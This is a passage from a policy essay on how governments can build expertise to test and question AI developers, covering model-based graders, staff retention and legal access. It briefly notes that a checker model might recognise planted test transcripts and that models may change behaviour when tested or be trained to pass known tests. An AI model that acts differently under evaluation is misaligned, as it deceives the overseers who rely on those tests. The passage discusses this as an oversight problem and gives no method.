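The best models come from the companies the government wants to check. If officials use a developer's model to grade another model from the same developer, both may have the same blind spots. A rival's model might do better, but developers use similar data and methods, so their models may still miss some of the same faults. If the model runs on a developer's computers, the developer might also see what the government is testing. The government might also lose access to the model during a dispute. A testing team that relied on Claude would have had to stop using it when Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic's products.

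Models that anyone can download solve some of these problems. The government can run them on its own machines, keep its tests secret and continue to use them even if the developer objects. But they are usually less capable than the best private models, and some of the strongest are Chinese. If CAISI used one of DeepSeek's models, for example, it would have to trust a model in which it has found security weaknesses.

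Officials can measure how well any model they use works as a checker. Suppose they take 10,000 transcripts of the grid model's work and add 50 with known faults. If the checker finds 45 of the 50, it probably catches about 90 percent of faults of that kind. But it could still miss every fault of a kind nobody thought to include. The checker might also look better than it is if it recognized the 50 planted transcripts. UK AISI studies whether models can recognize a test and change their behavior.

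AI tools help most with evaluation, where people can verify the results. They are riskier for specification. An official who asks Claude what the government should require from Anthropic, its developer, is in effect getting advice from the supplier. That advice may be useful, but the official needs to know enough to reject it. Developers have the same tools and usually get them first, so AI could increase the work a government has to check as fast as it increases the government's ability to check it.

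### Will the experts stay, and will they matter?

People hired in any of these ways may soon leave for better-paid jobs. There seem to be no public figures on how long UK AISI's technical staff stay, so its record on hiring is much clearer than its record on retention. If experts need six months to become useful, the government loses a quarter of the time it pays for when they stay two years, and an eighth when they stay four. Turnover makes expertise more expensive, but a government can cope with it if it keeps hiring. An expert who takes the government's secret tests to a company that has to pass them does much more damage. Rules that delay such moves would help but might also discourage people from joining.

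Others object that knowledge of AI goes out of date within months. The Bell Report said a year at a university every decade would keep government scientists current, which would be far too little for AI. But some knowledge lasts longer than the rest. A trick for getting past one chatbot's safeguards may stop working after the next update, but knowing how training data can leak into a test remains useful. Testers also refresh their knowledge by testing. UK AISI's staff see new models from several developers, while a developer's researchers mostly see that company's models.

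IFP expects that many of CAISSI's tests could run for years without major changes, freeing the center's engineers for other work. This is probably too optimistic for the most important dangers, because models improve quickly and developers can train them to do well on known tests. A sensible budget would assume that the center has to keep building new tests.

The risk that recruits share the developers' outlook is harder to deal with. Selling shares removes one conflict of interest but does not change what a person learned to see as normal at a former employer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, with the earlier numbers, a strong government team that wants what the government wants raises the official's expected benefit to 0.78B. If the team instead always prefers the company's favorite option, which is also the official's favorite only half the time, the expected benefit is (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9)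 × 0.5B = 0.48B, slightly less than the 0.505B from a small, loyal team.

Recruits from AI companies are unlikely to agree with their former employers on everything. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked at OpenAI, is a prominent critic of the way AI companies assess their own products. UK AISI also recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies, so people with different backgrounds can challenge one another. A recruit's outlook matters more in open-ended judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable before a launch, than when the evidence is easy to check. For example, a tester who has bypassed a model's safeguards can show colleagues how, whatever any of them thinks of the developer.

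The most serious objection is that expertise changes little if the experts cannot see the model or nobody has to listen to them. UK AISI's website mentions "privileged access" to developers' approaches, but that access apparently does not cover how they train their best models. More money would not by itself get UK AISI that information, and Young and Cantwell's bill would leave CAISSI dependent on what companies volunteer.

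The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that the White House study whether existing laws already let the government issue subpoenas, demand access to models or require companies to report incidents. It also proposes making the center's director the president's main adviser on AI risks, with the right to call urgent meetings of national security officials. That role would have helped in April 2026, when officials were trying to work out how Mythos could affect banks and power companies. But it would also give the White House more chances to influence the center's findings.

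Government experts can get some results without legal power, as CAISI's testers did when they got OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent. They can also help lawmakers decide which powers to create, since a legislature that does not know how developers test their models may demand the wrong documents. A government could therefore reasonably hire experts before it has settled what authority to give them, but it should not expect them to persuade a developer that has a lot to lose.

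### Matching developers or questioning them

A government does not have to match a developer to direct it better. Training a model on an industrial scale can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a research center. None of the budgets suggested for CAISSI could cover that every year along with its other work, but experiments on existing models need a few million dollars' worth of computing a year. At IFP's rates, ten experts for the power-grid project would add about $4.5 million.

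Those ten experts could not build the model, but they could make the company explain itself, and it would have less room to exaggerate because they had done similar work. They could ask which flaws it had left out of the training data and how it knew they were absent. They could ask to see earlier versions of the model and check whether it had ever become better at repairs without also becoming better at attacks. If the company said retraining would take four months, they could ask how long similar changes had taken before and which step was the slowest.

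Questioning is especially effective against claims that a model is safe, because one successful attack can disprove them. UK AISI's testers got past OpenAI's safeguards without needing to know how to build better ones. Showing that a model has no serious weaknesses is much harder, and the developer keeps most of its advantage in that task.

Redirection requires the most knowledge. The ten experts may conclude that the company's plan would take four months without knowing whether a different method would take only one. They could test the other method on a small model of their own, but results from small models do not always carry over to large ones. The company could therefore reasonably reply that the method would not work on the model the government is paying for.
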